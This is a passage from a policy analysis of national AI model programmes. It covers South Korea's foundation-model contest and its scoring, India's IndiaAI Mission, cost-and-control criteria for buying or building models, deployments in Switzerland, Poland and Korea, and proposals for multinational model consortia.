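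A national model can also provide customers for other local companies. Upstage, a South Korean start-up, works with FuriosaAI, a Korean AI chip designer that competes with Nvidia.

Supporters add that money spent on a domestic model stays in the country, whereas ChatGPT subscription fees go to California. This is only partly true as long as the chips are American. South Korea plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in a new frontier model from 2027, and 83 percent of that (3.9 trillion won) is for 10,000 Nvidia GPUs (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*).

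A government with an alternative to a foreign model can negotiate a lower price. Suppose a foreign model is worth $10 million a year to a ministry, which might pay almost that much if it had no other option. If a domestic model is worth $7 million a year and costs $2 million to run, it gives the ministry a net benefit of $5 million, so the ministry should pay no more than $5 million for the foreign one. A free Chinese model on the ministry's own servers would also lower the price, so bargaining power is a reason to have an alternative, but not necessarily a national one.

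Critics usually object that governments are bad at choosing companies. Officials know less than investors about which firm will succeed, and large firms are good at lobbying them. The chosen company may take public money for work it would have done anyway. Once ministers have called it a national champion, they are embarrassed to drop it, and the company can become lazy.

Defenders reply that a government can set conditions and cut off companies that fail to meet them, as South Korea's governments did from the 1960s by tying cheap credit to export results. Economists still disagree about how much of the country's growth this caused. Defenders also point out that private investors sometimes refuse to fund a whole type of work, in which case officials are not overriding any private judgement about individual firms.

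### How South Korea's contest works

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT launched its national AI foundation model project in June 2025. Foundation models include large language models. The project aimed to produce a Korean model with at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading ones, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026).

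The ministry chose five teams, each a consortium led by one company. LG AI Research and SK Telecom belong to two of South Korea's biggest business groups. Naver Cloud is part of the country's leading internet company, NC AI comes from a games company, and Upstage is a start-up. The government gives the teams GPUs and data, and in return they release their models openly. After each stage, the ministry scores the models, removes the weakest team or teams, and increases support for the others.

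The public contribution is large for a national model. Each surviving team had about 768 GPUs in the first half of 2026 and about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips in the second half. At a briefing reported in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침* (안, 2026), a ministry official valued the second-half support at roughly 40 billion won per team, based on the cost of renting the chips for six months. For three teams, this comes to 120 billion won, or about $89 million, well above Singapore's whole budget for SEA-LION.

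### What "from scratch" permits

The teams had to train their models from scratch. They presented their first models on 30 December 2025, and within days they were arguing with critics about what the rule meant.

The head of Sionic AI, another Korean company, accused Upstage of deriving its model from one by the Chinese company Zhipu. The evidence was a close match between the two models in a small group of parameters that rescale numbers as they pass through the model. These parameters usually start at one and stay positive, so they can look very similar in unrelated models. Upstage showed its training records publicly, and its accuser apologised.

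The complaint against Naver Cloud was better founded. Its model could process images, and it used the vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen, including the parameters Alibaba had trained. A vision encoder turns an image into numbers that the language model can use. Naver acknowledged this but said that the encoder was a standard component it could replace and that the core of the model was its own. Critics also noticed that some of SK Telecom's code resembled code from the Chinese company DeepSeek. SK Telecom said that this code was for running the finished model and that the company had trained the parameters itself.

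In January 2026 the ministry ruled that teams could use published designs and code but had to train their models' parameters from scratch. Naver Cloud did not meet this requirement and left the contest, although its scores were high enough to advance. NC AI left because its scores were too low. Upstage and SK Telecom stayed in.

The ruling makes little sense as a security measure, because Naver already had its own copy of the encoder and all five teams depended much more on Nvidia. It is easier to defend as industrial policy, because a company that borrows a trained encoder doesn't learn how to train one. But the rule forces each team to use scarce computing power to train parts that are freely available, which makes it harder to reach 95 percent of foreign rivals' performance.

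With two teams gone, the ministry changed its plan and opened an extra place. The place went to Motif Technologies, a start-up that had separated from the AI infrastructure company Moreh in February 2025. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that the change brought further criticism of the contest's fairness.

### The August round

The second evaluation awarded 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for the judgement of experts and 25 for the judgement of users. The ministry announced the result on 18 August 2026 without individual scores. It published them nine days later, after Motif had asked for them and the other teams had agreed. 최, 안 and 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*, list them in full:

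| Team | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif had the best benchmark score but was eliminated because both the experts and the users ranked it last. The user score combined 15 points from people who use AI professionally and 10 from a panel of 185 members of the public, whom the ministry chose at random from about 1,400 volunteers.

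The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from many tests, accounted for 25 of the 40 benchmark points. Motif's model scored 47 on the index, Upstage's 37, SK Telecom's 35 and LG's 31. The ministry said Motif's result was the tenth best in the world and the best from outside the United States and China (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*).

Motif objected that its 16-point lead over LG on the index had shrunk to about four points in the contest. The ministry appears to have simply divided the index by four, so that a score of 100 would have earned all 25 points. No team came near 100, so much of the range went unused. This choice of scale has nothing to do with how good the models are, but it affected the result. If the ministry had instead given the leader 25 points and the others a proportionate share, Motif would have finished about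 one point ahead of LG, and LG would have been eliminated. The ministry says that it discussed the criteria with the teams several times and that none of them objected to the final version beforehand.

Motif also asked whether the users had known which company made each model, since people might favour a familiar name such as LG. The question is reasonable, because Motif lost more points with users than with experts. After a complaint during the round about benchmark-gaming, in which developers tune a model to do well on known tests, the ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate. The company found no evidence of systematic memorisation.

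A low user score may reflect a real weakness. A model can solve hard test problems and still ignore instructions, write awkward Korean or give answers twice as long as needed. Motif has 14 people working directly on its models, and its chief executive now says the next one needs more of the later training that improves usability. If the government wants a model that hospitals and factories will adopt, it should give user scores heavy weight.

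But the ministry also judged the companies, praising SK Telecom for large-scale commercial deployments and Upstage for putting its model into the internet portal Daum. These achievements depend on already having customers, so a contest that rewards them will favour established companies, as critics of national champions would expect. A start-up can still get through, as Upstage did, but Upstage had a large portal to help it.

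The project's two aims therefore favored different candidates. Motif was the strongest candidate for getting close to the world's best models, while the other three were stronger for getting Korean companies and public bodies to use Korean AI. The ministry had wanted both since 2025, but the August scoring gave more weight to adoption.

### A second, much larger project

In August the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, questioned whether an evaluation system from a year and a half earlier was still valid when AI changes every three to six months. Reports followed that the ministry might cancel the contest's final round. In October the ministry confirmed that the contest would continue, but also announced a separate frontier project.

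The vice-minister, Ryu Je-myung, explained why in an interview with reporters, transcribed in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진* (안, 2026). Companies and experts had told the ministry that giving 1,000 GPUs to each of several rivals would never close the gap with frontier models, and that the country had to concentrate its resources. Ryu said competing on equal terms with American companies was unrealistic. The new goal is a model nearly as good as the best Chinese open models.

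Under the frontier project, the government will buy a stake in the companies instead of simply providing GPUs as before, so that the public shares in any profit. The companies must now match the government's money with private investment. Besides the Nvidia chips, the budget includes 800 billion won for training data. The ministry planned to invite applications in December 2026, once parliament had passed the budget, and to choose the recipients around February 2027.

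The final round of the original contest should end in the same month. Earlier plans had scheduled the decision for the end of 2026. As of early December, SK Telecom, Upstage and LG were still competing for two places. Each winner will get 1,000 GPUs for 2027 and can either join the frontier project or adapt its model for particular industries.

Some Korean academics doubt that the country needs both programmes. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to use the frontier model if it succeeds, which would leave the winners of the first contest with few users. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University warned against paying twice for the same datasets and wanted the government to specify its target, since next year's frontier will differ from today's. Both spoke to Lee (2026) for *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*. The politician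 Han Dong-hoon was harsher about the ministry's claim that circumstances had changed. Han wrote that American and Chinese AI was already advancing when the project began, and that "what was lacking was our strategy".

Bae answers that industry does not always need the largest model, and that cost, speed and security matter too. This is true and fits the August scoring well. But the ministry announced a different purpose in 2025, and a company that wants a cheap, secure model can already choose from many open ones.

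### India's shared computing

India approved its IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.1 billion) over five years for models, computing, data and training people. In January 2025 it invited proposals for models and received 506. By August 2026 it had selected 20, as 김 (2026) reports in *인도도 독자 AI 키운다…세계 각국 기술 자립 속도전*, a survey of national efforts for ZDNet Korea. The mission had also built a shared pool of more than 45,000 GPUs by June 2026.

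The recipients include start-ups and universities. Sarvam AI has developed models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. BharatGen, a consortium under the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, is building models, including Param2, for many Indian languages. Chariot Artificial Intelligence was one of the first four teams the mission chose.

The terms are clearest for Soket AI, a Bengaluru start-up with about 20 employees. Its $27 million funding round, announced on 1 December 2026, consisted of $21 million from the government and $6 million from private investors such as Bajaj Finance. Only $1.6 million of the government's contribution was cash. Data storage made up $1.8 million, and the use of 1,536 Nvidia H100 chips for a year made up $17.6 million. If the chips run all the time, they provide 13.5 million GPU hours, more than twice the computing that Switzerland used for its final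 Apertus run, at about $1.31 per hour. The government can convert 60 percent of its contribution into shares, and the other 40 percent is a grant.

Soket used the support to develop EKA-1, a 26-billion-parameter model for mathematics, code, reasoning and multi-step tasks. Its training focused on 22 Indian languages and about 20 others, including Burmese and Sinhala. The final training run cost $2–3 million, out of $10–12 million for all research and development. The company has published the weights and hopes to sell to banks and armed forces that worry about foreign models. Hindustan Times' *Two government-backed startups release sovereign AI models* (2026) reports that the model can run on a network isolated from the internet.

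Chariot-1, which the government launched on 26 November 2026, handles Indian scripts with a method called IndicShift. Hindi, Bengali and Tamil use different characters, but their alphabets have a common ancestor and many letters correspond. IndicShift maps 1,012 characters from 12 scripts onto 350 shared letters. A word that several languages share can then have the same spelling inside the model, which helps the model apply what it learns in one language to another. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports the developers' results, in which their method used up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than OpenAI's tokenizer on Indian text and improved performance in Indian languages by 5 to 8 percent with the same amount of computing.

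"Up to" describes the best case, and the announcement does not say which OpenAI tokenizer Chariot used. Newer ones handle Indian scripts much better than older ones, so the saving could be smaller in practice. IndicShift is still a useful product of the mission because Chariot released it as open source, so other developers can use it even if Chariot-1 does not succeed. The launch also included a speech generator for English and ten Indian languages.

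India's approach avoids some of South Korea's troubles. No company is eliminated from a public contest, and officials don't have to decide whether a telecoms company's customers make its model better. But India has no equivalent of South Korea's August table. South Korea put four models through the same tests and eventually published the results, so a Korean hospital can compare them. Announcements such as Chariot's, which uses its own methods and comparisons, are much less useful to an Indian hospital.

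The mission also spreads its resources thinly. Ryu argues that 1,000 advanced GPUs per team are too few to compete at the frontier, and the same applies to Soket's 1,536 older ones. Several of the Indian teams are working on broadly similar multilingual models, and each pays for its own failed experiments. The extra spending is reasonable if the aim is to train many engineers, but high if the aim is a single very good model. Soket plans a 120-billion-parameter model in early 2027 and one with more than a trillion parameters later that year, for which it will need far more money.

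### What the programmes have produced

Both programmes have produced models, and South Korea's are good. It is harder to tell whether they have produced companies, exports or skilled people that would not otherwise exist. Most of the companies in South Korea's contest were already building models before it started. Naver's HyperClovaX was old enough to be included in the 2025 tests of cultural knowledge described earlier, and LG presented the fourth version of its EXAONE model only weeks after the project began.

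Soket is the best evidence that public money made a difference. It spent years trying to raise private money for its own model, but investors wanted it to build applications on top of existing models. The government then provided 78 percent of its funding round. Soket would probably have survived without this support, but it is hard to see how it would have paid for EKA-1. 中财网's *印度政府2700万重金支持 Soket本土AI模型突围* (2026), a brief item on a Chinese financial news site, reports that Soket works with defence and banking organisations but has no paying customers.

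Motif is a more complicated case. It was founded before the contest, but it trained Motif 3 while it had the government's GPUs. Nvidia's investment arm contacted Motif in July 2026 after seeing a preview of the model, and in November Nvidia announced that it planned to invest. The deal has not closed, and neither side has disclosed the amount. *엔비디아가 선택한 국산 AI 모티프…"내년 1분기부터 수익 창출"* (서, 2026), an interview with Motif's chief executive, reports that the company expects its first cash flow from selling access to its models in early 2027.

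The same interview shows how open release can spread a model's benefits without earning its developer any money. The telecoms company KT charges customers for access to Motif 3 but owes Motif no fee, because Motif's licence allows anyone to use the model commercially. This is good for KT and its customers, and is arguably what the public paid for. But Motif plans a more restrictive licence for its next model so that it can earn money from it.

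Exports are harder to find. In November 2026 Naver signed a contract worth 2 trillion won ($1.5 billion) with an American AI company, but Lee (2026) reports in *Naver clinches $1.5 bil. AI computing deal with US firm* that it is for computing services. Naver is renting out GPUs in its data centres, not selling its language model, and it had been out of the contest for ten months when it signed. Upstage intends to add other Asian languages to its model and sell it in the region, which would be better evidence of exports if it happens.

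An unnamed industry official told Nam that the Korean contest had enlarged the talent pool. This is plausible because engineers at five companies, and then a sixth, had to train large models under pressure. But nobody seems to have counted these engineers or checked how many would have done similar work at the same companies without the contest. The official also said that eliminated companies risked looking technically weak, and Ryu later admitted that the contest had created a stigma.

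The companies that lost the ministry's contest have still done rather well. Naver Cloud is developing AI for defence and has won a government project for a cybersecurity model. NC AI leads a 49.4 billion won government project on AI agents, according to *독파모 그 후…네이버·NC AI·모티프, 각자의 길에서 도약한다* (남, 2026). On 30 November the state gave Motif's chief executive a medal for the company's work on AI models. A ministry official said that Naver Cloud and NC AI were growing regardless of their results in the contest. The official meant this as encouragement, but it also suggests that winning may matter less than the contest implied. Or taking part may have helped all of them. The companies' success alone cannot show which explanation is right.

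The effect of government support could be easier to study in India than in South Korea. India rejected 486 of 506 proposals, and some of those teams must have come close to selection. If India's AI mission published its rankings, researchers could in a few years compare the narrowly rejected teams with the narrowly successful ones to see which had hired more engineers, raised more private money and sold more abroad. South Korea has already published its scores, but four teams are too few for such a study, and the government continued to support the ones it eliminated.

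## Buying, building or sharing: whether a national model is worth having

South Korea and India are trying to create an AI industry. Most governments want something simpler, a model that officials and citizens can use, and they can get one without training it. Lu and colleagues, several of whom worked on Singapore's SEA-LION or Switzerland's Apertus, offer a framework for deciding whether to buy a model, build one or combine the two, and advise governments to decide separately for each use. Public bodies in Singapore and Switzerland rely on commercial and open models, rather than the national model, for much of their less sensitive work.

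### The options and the criteria

A government can buy API access to a model, or a private copy that runs in a secure environment and does not change unexpectedly. It can also build a model, either by training one from scratch or by adapting an open-weight model.

One way to combine the two is the kind of document search that SkillsFuture Singapore uses. A government can also license a company's base model and fine-tune it on its own files. France and Germany chose a shared service in November 2025, when they announced a partnership with Mistral and the German software company SAP. The service uses European data centres, and a board of European nationals oversees it.

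Lu and colleagues compare the options on control, safety (including privacy), cost, capacity, cultural fit and upkeep. They give the criteria no weights, so two ministers could use the framework and reach opposite answers. It is more useful for a single task, where one or two criteria usually decide the matter. Here is how it might apply to two very different tasks:

| Criterion | Translating confidential court papers | A general chatbot for the public |
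|---|---|---|
| Control | The papers should not leave the court | Users can switch to another chatbot if it stops |
| Safety | A leak could expose witnesses or children | Bad advice could reach a very large number of people |
| Cost | Small volume, so the bill is small either way | Large volume, so the price per answer matters |
| Capacity | A small team can adapt and run a model | The service needs many servers and constant monitoring |
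| Cultural fit | Precise legal terms in a few languages | Anything from tax forms to football |
| Upkeep | Legal language changes slowly | Users compare it with the latest ChatGPT |

### Court papers

Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court already faces a task similar to the first one. Its 40 judges and more than 170 clerks deal with 7,000 to 8,000 appeals a year, according to the Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence*. In 2025 the court introduced ChatTF, its own alternative to ChatGPT, which staff can use to translate and summarise documents.

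*Open Source AI @ Swiss Federal Supreme Court*, by the court's head of IT (Brunner, 2026), explains how ChatTF handles confidential text. Staff can choose between several models. If they pick ChatGPT or Gemini, software removes identifying details from the prompt before sending it and restores them in the answer. Prompts to Llama 3.3 or Apertus are sent unchanged.

Removing names is an imperfect protection. The court also uses AI to suggest what to black out in its published judgments, and that program finds about 92 percent of the details it should. If the software that cleans prompts is about as good, roughly 8 percent of identifying details would still reach an American company, which is a strong reason to run the model in-house.

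A commercial API would be cheaper, but the difference would hardly matter to the court, which spent almost 115 million Swiss francs in 2024. If a model read and wrote 100,000 tokens for each of 8,000 appeals, an API priced at $5 per million tokens would cost $4,000 a year. Running two GPUs all year at $2 an hour each would cost about $35,000.

Quality is a more serious objection. *SwiLTra-Bench* (2025) collects more than 180,000 matching passages from Swiss laws, court decisions and press releases in the four national languages and English. In its tests, frontier models translated best across all document types. Fine-tuning considerably improved small open models' translations, so a court that keeps its papers in-house can recover some of the quality it loses by not using a frontier model. Models have changed since those tests, but a court would still need someone to check the translations.

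For this task, a court should run an open-weight model on its own machines and fine-tune it on legal translations. That doesn't require a Swiss model. ChatTF treats the American model Llama exactly as it treats the Swiss model Apertus.

### A public chatbot

A court can choose which tools its judges' clerks use, but a model offered to the public has to compete for users. Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Airbus for AI*, put ChatGPT's share of the world market for consumer chatbots at about 80 percent in July 2025. Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, had less than 4 percent even in France. Lu and colleagues warn that a government is unlikely to win users in markets like this. They say it should look for work that companies neglect or that people would rather trust a public body to do.

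A chatbot that answers questions about bin collections or residence permits should look up the answers in official documents, so local knowledge is a weaker argument for using a national model here than it first appears. Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, tested Apertus in ZüriCityGPT, a tool that searches city information to answer residents' questions. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports that one answer about the city's population was wrong partly because the search software had picked an outdated source, which a better model would not have fixed.

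Liip's most important criterion is faithfulness, meaning that the retrieved sources support every part of an answer. Apertus did worse on this than commercial models, although version 1.5, released in July 2026, narrowed the gap and more often answered that it lacked information.

Owning the machines could make more financial sense for the chatbot than for the court. If two million people each ask five questions a month, and each question takes 3,000 tokens including the retrieved passages, the service uses 360 billion tokens a year. At $5 per million tokens, that costs $1.8 million, which would rent about 13 servers with eight GPUs each. That is probably enough to run a mid-sized open model. A cheaper commercial model could make buying the better choice, so a ministry should ask for quotes before deciding.

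The sensible choice for most governments is therefore to buy or download the most faithful model they can afford and use it with a well-maintained search of official documents. The case for training a national model for this purpose is weak.

### The argument that national models waste money

The Guardian's *Governments are spending billions on their own ‘sovereign’ AI technologies* (2025) reported experts' warnings that badly planned projects could waste public money that might be better spent on regulation, data security and skills. A commentary in The Straits Times the same month said that, for most countries, building a foundation model could become "an expensive exercise in futility". The United States Studies Centre's *Why Australia shouldn't pursue sovereign AI* adds that taxpayers may have to keep supporting the companies involved, as they often do with steelmakers.

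Part of the argument is that frontier models improve faster than a national team can. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a company that builds products on Apertus, told Ibrahim that the first version was around two years behind the best American models at launch. In an interview with the Swiss IT company ti&m, Martin Jaggi of the Apertus team put open-weight models only a few months behind the frontier, and fully open models, whose training data is also public, a few months behind those. Magnolfi's estimate seems closer for Apertus. Before fine-tuning, the model only matched Llama 3.1, which was more than a year old when Apertus launched. Jaggi also expected a completely new Apertus model in late 2026, but it is now officially planned for 2027.

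Supporters reply that governments rarely need the best model. Pak-Sun Ting, the founder of Votee AI in Hong Kong, which spent about $250,000 training its Cantonese model, makes this point in Gordon (2026), *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice*. Ting sells such models, but the court example supports him, because a translator that was good enough last year is still good enough unless its users now expect more.

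The headline sums can also make national models look more expensive than they are. Governments are spending billions on sovereign AI, but most of it goes on data centres and chips, which can run any model. Apertus's final training run would have cost about $12 million at ordinary rental prices, which is a small part of what critics count as waste, though still a lot for a model nobody uses.

The objection that good open-weight models are already free is harder to answer. Lu and colleagues partly agree with it, saying that countries short of money or experts are often better off adapting an existing model. Their view carries some weight because they have trained national models.

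They also give a reason not to rely only on buying. Skill in training models comes from practice, so a country that waits builds up what they call "capability debt" and finds it harder to catch up later, even if computing gets cheaper. A small training project, or a good set of national tests, keeps open the option of building a large model without committing the country to one. The government can then review its choice when a supplier raises prices or open models improve. An event like the June 2026 cut-off, which Hazell (2026) treats as a warning in *UK Sovereign AI*, should prompt such a review.

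Keeping options open is a good reason to fund small projects, but not every large one, because almost any spending can be justified that way. A ministry that uses this argument should say in advance what its staff will learn and when it would stop the project.

Some users need the training data disclosed as well as the weights. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Ibrahim that the organisation adapted Switzerland's Apertus for a version of SEA-LION because it wanted to know exactly what data the model had learned from, which Meta and Alibaba do not disclose. Switzerland's spending therefore produced something useful that free models from large companies did not provide, and Singapore got it without paying for the training. If a few countries publish fully open models, the others have less reason to train their own.

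### Who uses national models

The remaining objection is that people will not use the national model. Tan and colleagues, who want governments to build AI together, wrote in August 2025 that existing programmes had resulted in "publicly-funded models that are not actually being used". More evidence has appeared since, but little of it measures how many people use the models.

Switzerland's Apertus model had passed four million downloads by September 2026. Download counts don't show how many people use the model, because one company may download it many times while testing software and another may download it once and serve thousands of people. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, knows of at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 adapted versions. Jaggi says the team cannot fully track the use of an open model.

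The best-documented deployment is in the canton of Ticino, whose officials work in Italian and translate many confidential documents. They may use the online translator DeepL, but have to remove personal details by hand where necessary. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes a replacement that runs in the canton's own data centre. Artificialy built it from the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model. The canton planned to try it with about 100 employees before offering it more widely. Its migration office expects to benefit most.

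Artificialy tested several models on translation. The small Apertus scored 90 percent before fine-tuning and 94 percent afterwards, while Meta's Llama Scout scored 91.4 percent. CNAS cites this as a case of Apertus translating better than an American model. The comparison is not quite fair, because it uses the fine-tuned Apertus, while Llama, as far as the published scores show, was not fine-tuned. Fine-tuning might have improved Llama's score just as much.

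Ticino could already keep its documents private without Apertus, because its previous tool ran on Mixtral, a French model. The canton switched partly because the Swiss developers of Apertus had published its training data and method. The developers treated website owners as consenting unless they had objected, so the canton's head of systems, Rudi Belotti, was not quite right to believe that all the data had been released for AI training.

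Jaggi also mentions a pilot in the city of Zurich and gives the address of an open-model version of ZüriCityGPT. Liip, the agency that tested Apertus there, had not used the model in any client project by September 2026 because it thought the model "wasn't ready yet". Apertus's developers may soon know more about what ordinary users want. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that the privacy company Proton will send them feedback that users of its AI assistant, Lumo, choose to give.

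Poland's PLLuM has a much larger potential audience. According to Radio Kielce's *Udostępniono polską sztuczną inteligencję PLLuM*, the government released 18 versions, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and set up a consortium to bring the models into public offices and mObywatel, the national app for identity documents and public services. The Polish Ministry of Digital Affairs told parliament that it had introduced or made available a PLLuM assistant by the end of 2025. OECD's *Virtual assistant in mObywatel* (2026) says the assistant is meant to help people find their way around public services and offer a verified alternative to general chatbots.

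This is a better use of a national model than competing with ChatGPT, because people already open the app for official business. The app had 11 million users in January 2026, according to Standerski (2026), a deputy minister, and 13.5 million by October, according to Geekweek Interia's *mObywatel ma już 13,5 mln użytkowników. Będą kolejne nowości*. But people use the app mostly to carry a digital identity card, and the government does not appear to have published how many of them have tried the assistant, how many used it again or how often its answers were right.

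South Korea's rules give local models a kind of protected market. Government agencies, banks, defence contractors and some other organisations must keep their internal networks physically separate from the internet, so they cannot use ChatGPT on them. On 19 August 2026 the telecoms company KT launched a server for these customers. According to International Business Times' *Korea's First Sovereign AI Appliance Ships* (2026), it is the first product on the market to combine a Korean AI chip, from Rebellions, with a Korean language model, KT's own Mi:dm.

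KT's server uses a Korean chip, while most national projects run on Nvidia's. The Korean model matters less to a customer who only has to follow the network rules, since running Qwen or Llama on a disconnected server would also meet them. KT has not published sales or user numbers, so it is too early to say whether offices want the product.

So far, national models have been used mainly inside closed institutions, where a small model can do a defined job. There is little sign of the public choosing them over foreign chatbots. Governments could make this much clearer by publishing the number of monthly users, the share who return, and the rate of wrong answers, though ministries that paid for a model have an obvious reason to publish download counts instead.

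### Working with a large company

A country whose language has few speakers can try to improve a foreign model instead of building its own. Iceland, with roughly 400,000 people, did this with OpenAI, in an arrangement made public when GPT-4 launched in March 2023. Miðeind, an Icelandic language-technology company, organised about 40 volunteers to judge the model's answers in Icelandic, and OpenAI used their judgements to fine-tune it.

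This approach is appealing because improvements to ChatGPT immediately reach Icelanders, who were going to use it anyway, and Iceland doesn't pay for chips or a training run. It is harder to establish how much the volunteers' work improved GPT-4's Icelandic. In OpenAI's own tests, the model answered 76.5 percent of a translated general-knowledge exam correctly in Icelandic, compared with 85.5 percent in English and 77.5 percent in Welsh, for which OpenAI had announced no similar project. The exam measures knowledge more than fluency, so it could have missed what the volunteers improved. Later models write better Icelandic, but they have also improved in most other languages.

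Iceland also got no copy of the model, so OpenAI decides whether its next model will be as good at Icelandic. A small country could protect itself by keeping the rights to its volunteers' work and offering the same examples to every developer. It would then still have the examples if the partnership ended, and any open-weight model could be trained on them too.

Other governments have asked a foreign company to build a model for them. Gordon reports that Humain, which is backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, presented an Arabic model in September 2026 that the Chinese company MiniMax had developed. Another Chinese company, 01.AI, gave direct technical help with Kazakhstan's AlemLLM, which reportedly uses a proprietary Chinese base. Such a deal can produce a capable model quickly, but local engineers learn less from it. The buyer's control depends on the contract, above all on whether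 the buyer receives the weights and may keep modifying them.

### Sharing a model between countries

Countries that share a language or a problem can split the cost of a model. Latin America has gone furthest with a regional model. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence launched Latam-GPT in February 2026 after two years of work and about two dozen partnerships, according to International Intrigue's *Should all countries launch their own LLMs?*. Latam-GPT's developers want the region "to have independence and make decisions" about how AI affects society.

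The project adapts Meta's Llama 3.1. Press reports at its launch put the budget at about $550,000, which could not have paid for training a large model from scratch. The partners mainly share text and local expertise, which no single country in the region had enough of. The project's independence is limited because the next version will need a new base model from an outside developer.

OpenEuroLLM began in February 2025 with 20 universities, companies and computing centres. It aims to produce open models that cover all the EU's official languages and several others. Its budget of €37.4 million, a little over half of it from the European Union, averages less than €2 million per organisation.

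Tan and colleagues doubt that research consortia like this can produce something people will use. They think each partner pursues its own research agenda and competes for a fixed pot of money, while nobody is responsible for a product. They propose a company modelled on Airbus, which European governments created because their own aircraft makers were too small to compete with Boeing. Countries such as Canada, Germany, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Switzerland would combine their existing projects to pretrain models together and sell them through one API. A national body in each country would adapt the models to its language, run them in local data centres and deal with the public, much as national airlines fly jointly built aircraft.

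Under the proposal, ten people could build a first service from existing open models in three months, using 100,000 GPU hours (about $150,000). Four laboratories, rather than twenty, would join at the start.

The comparison with Airbus is more helpful on organisation than on timing. An airliner sells for decades, so its makers can spend years negotiating who builds the wings. A model is outdated within a year or so, and a single training run is difficult to divide among countries. Tan and colleagues mention a cost of $2 billion for a leading frontier model, which makes their claim that a consortium would "immediately become a global contender" hard to accept. A few governments could raise that sum, but they would have to raise it again each time their model became outdated.

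### What sharing solves, and what it makes harder

Countries can save money by sharing the pretraining of a model. If n countries each pretrain a model at cost F and then adapt it at cost a, they spend n × (F + a). If they share the pretraining, they spend F + n × a. Suppose F is about $18 million, the figure given earlier for repeating the Apertus run, and a is $152,000, the figure for adapting a 70-billion-parameter SEA-LION model. Ten countries would then pay about $182 million separately or $19.5 million together. They could also spend the full $182 million on one much stronger shared model.

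Sharing helps even more with staffing, since ten national projects need ten teams of scarce specialists. Tan and colleagues also argue that a joint company would be harder for a large foreign company to buy than a single national one. They cite Silo, a Finnish AI company that had used publicly funded supercomputers before the American chipmaker AMD acquired it.

But if the shared model is open, a country can download it after others have paid for it, as Singapore did with Apertus. If every country waits for others to pay, nobody will, so members need some benefit that outsiders do not get, such as computing time, training for their own engineers or a say in what goes into the model.

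Giving each partner a say in a shared model also leads to disputes. Each language needs room in the shared tokenizer's vocabulary. Latam-GPT has a fairly easy task here because Spanish and Portuguese cover most of the region, although it might serve speakers of Quechua or Guaraní less well. A consortium of Germany, Japan and South Korea has to serve three unrelated languages and two non-Latin writing systems from the start. SEA-LION's looser arrangement seems to work. Singapore pays for most of it, while partners in Thailand and Indonesia help to collect data and train local versions.

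Members' copyright laws also differ. One country may let developers train on newspapers without permission while another requires a licence. The simplest solution is to follow the strictest member's rules, but the model then learns from less text, and the other members have paid for a model limited by restrictions they did not want. The members must also agree how the model should describe a disputed border, or leave that to each country's fine-tuning.

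Some joint technology projects between governments have gone badly. Tan and colleagues cite Gaia-X, a European cloud project that infighting damaged, and Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, which had long delays as member states argued about budgets. To limit such problems, they want the company to have no permanent national quotas for its work and a plan for closing it if it misses its targets.

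Members should also agree at the start whether a country that leaves can keep the model's weights. If the model is open, it can, but it loses the team and the shared computers and may be unable to train a successor. If the consortium keeps the weights private so that it can sell access, a member without its own copy depends on the consortium much as a ministry that pays for ChatGPT depends on OpenAI, although the supplier is an ally. The proposal for national bodies to run their own versions would avoid this, provided each body receives the full weights, the training code and the right to keep using both after a dispute.

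## Government control over what a national model says, and how safe it is

A country with its own model does not have to negotiate with partners over how the model describes a disputed border, but someone in the country, possibly a government minister, still has to decide.

### How a developer's choices reach the answers

A developer first influences a model's answers by choosing its training text. The Latvian company Tilde filtered Russian state propaganda out of the text for its model of European languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) explains why. Russia in effect criminalizes public disagreement with the state's position on LGBT rights, so Russian web pages on the subject mostly repeat that position, and a model trained on them would learn it as the ordinary view. Removing such pages is also a political choice, but Tilde disclosed it, so people who disagree know what to object to.

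The developer also chooses the fine-tuning examples. If every question about the president in those examples gets a polite change of subject, the model will probably respond the same way to questions the examples don't cover. *We're Cooked!* (2026), a study of political bias in translated recipes, cites research by Bladon and Bent that traced a significant part of models' geopolitical bias to training after pretraining.

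Developers also write rules for what counts as a good answer, and people or other models score answers by those rules during training. Apertus's charter is one such set of rules. In China the state supplies some of the rules, including the "core socialist" values mentioned earlier. Since August 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public (Pan and Xu, 2026, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*).

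An output filter is a separate program that checks the question or the answer and can replace the answer with a fixed message. It usually runs on the owner's computers, so it isn't included when someone downloads the weights. Every downloaded copy does keep the refusals that the model learned in fine-tuning.

### The complaint about foreign models

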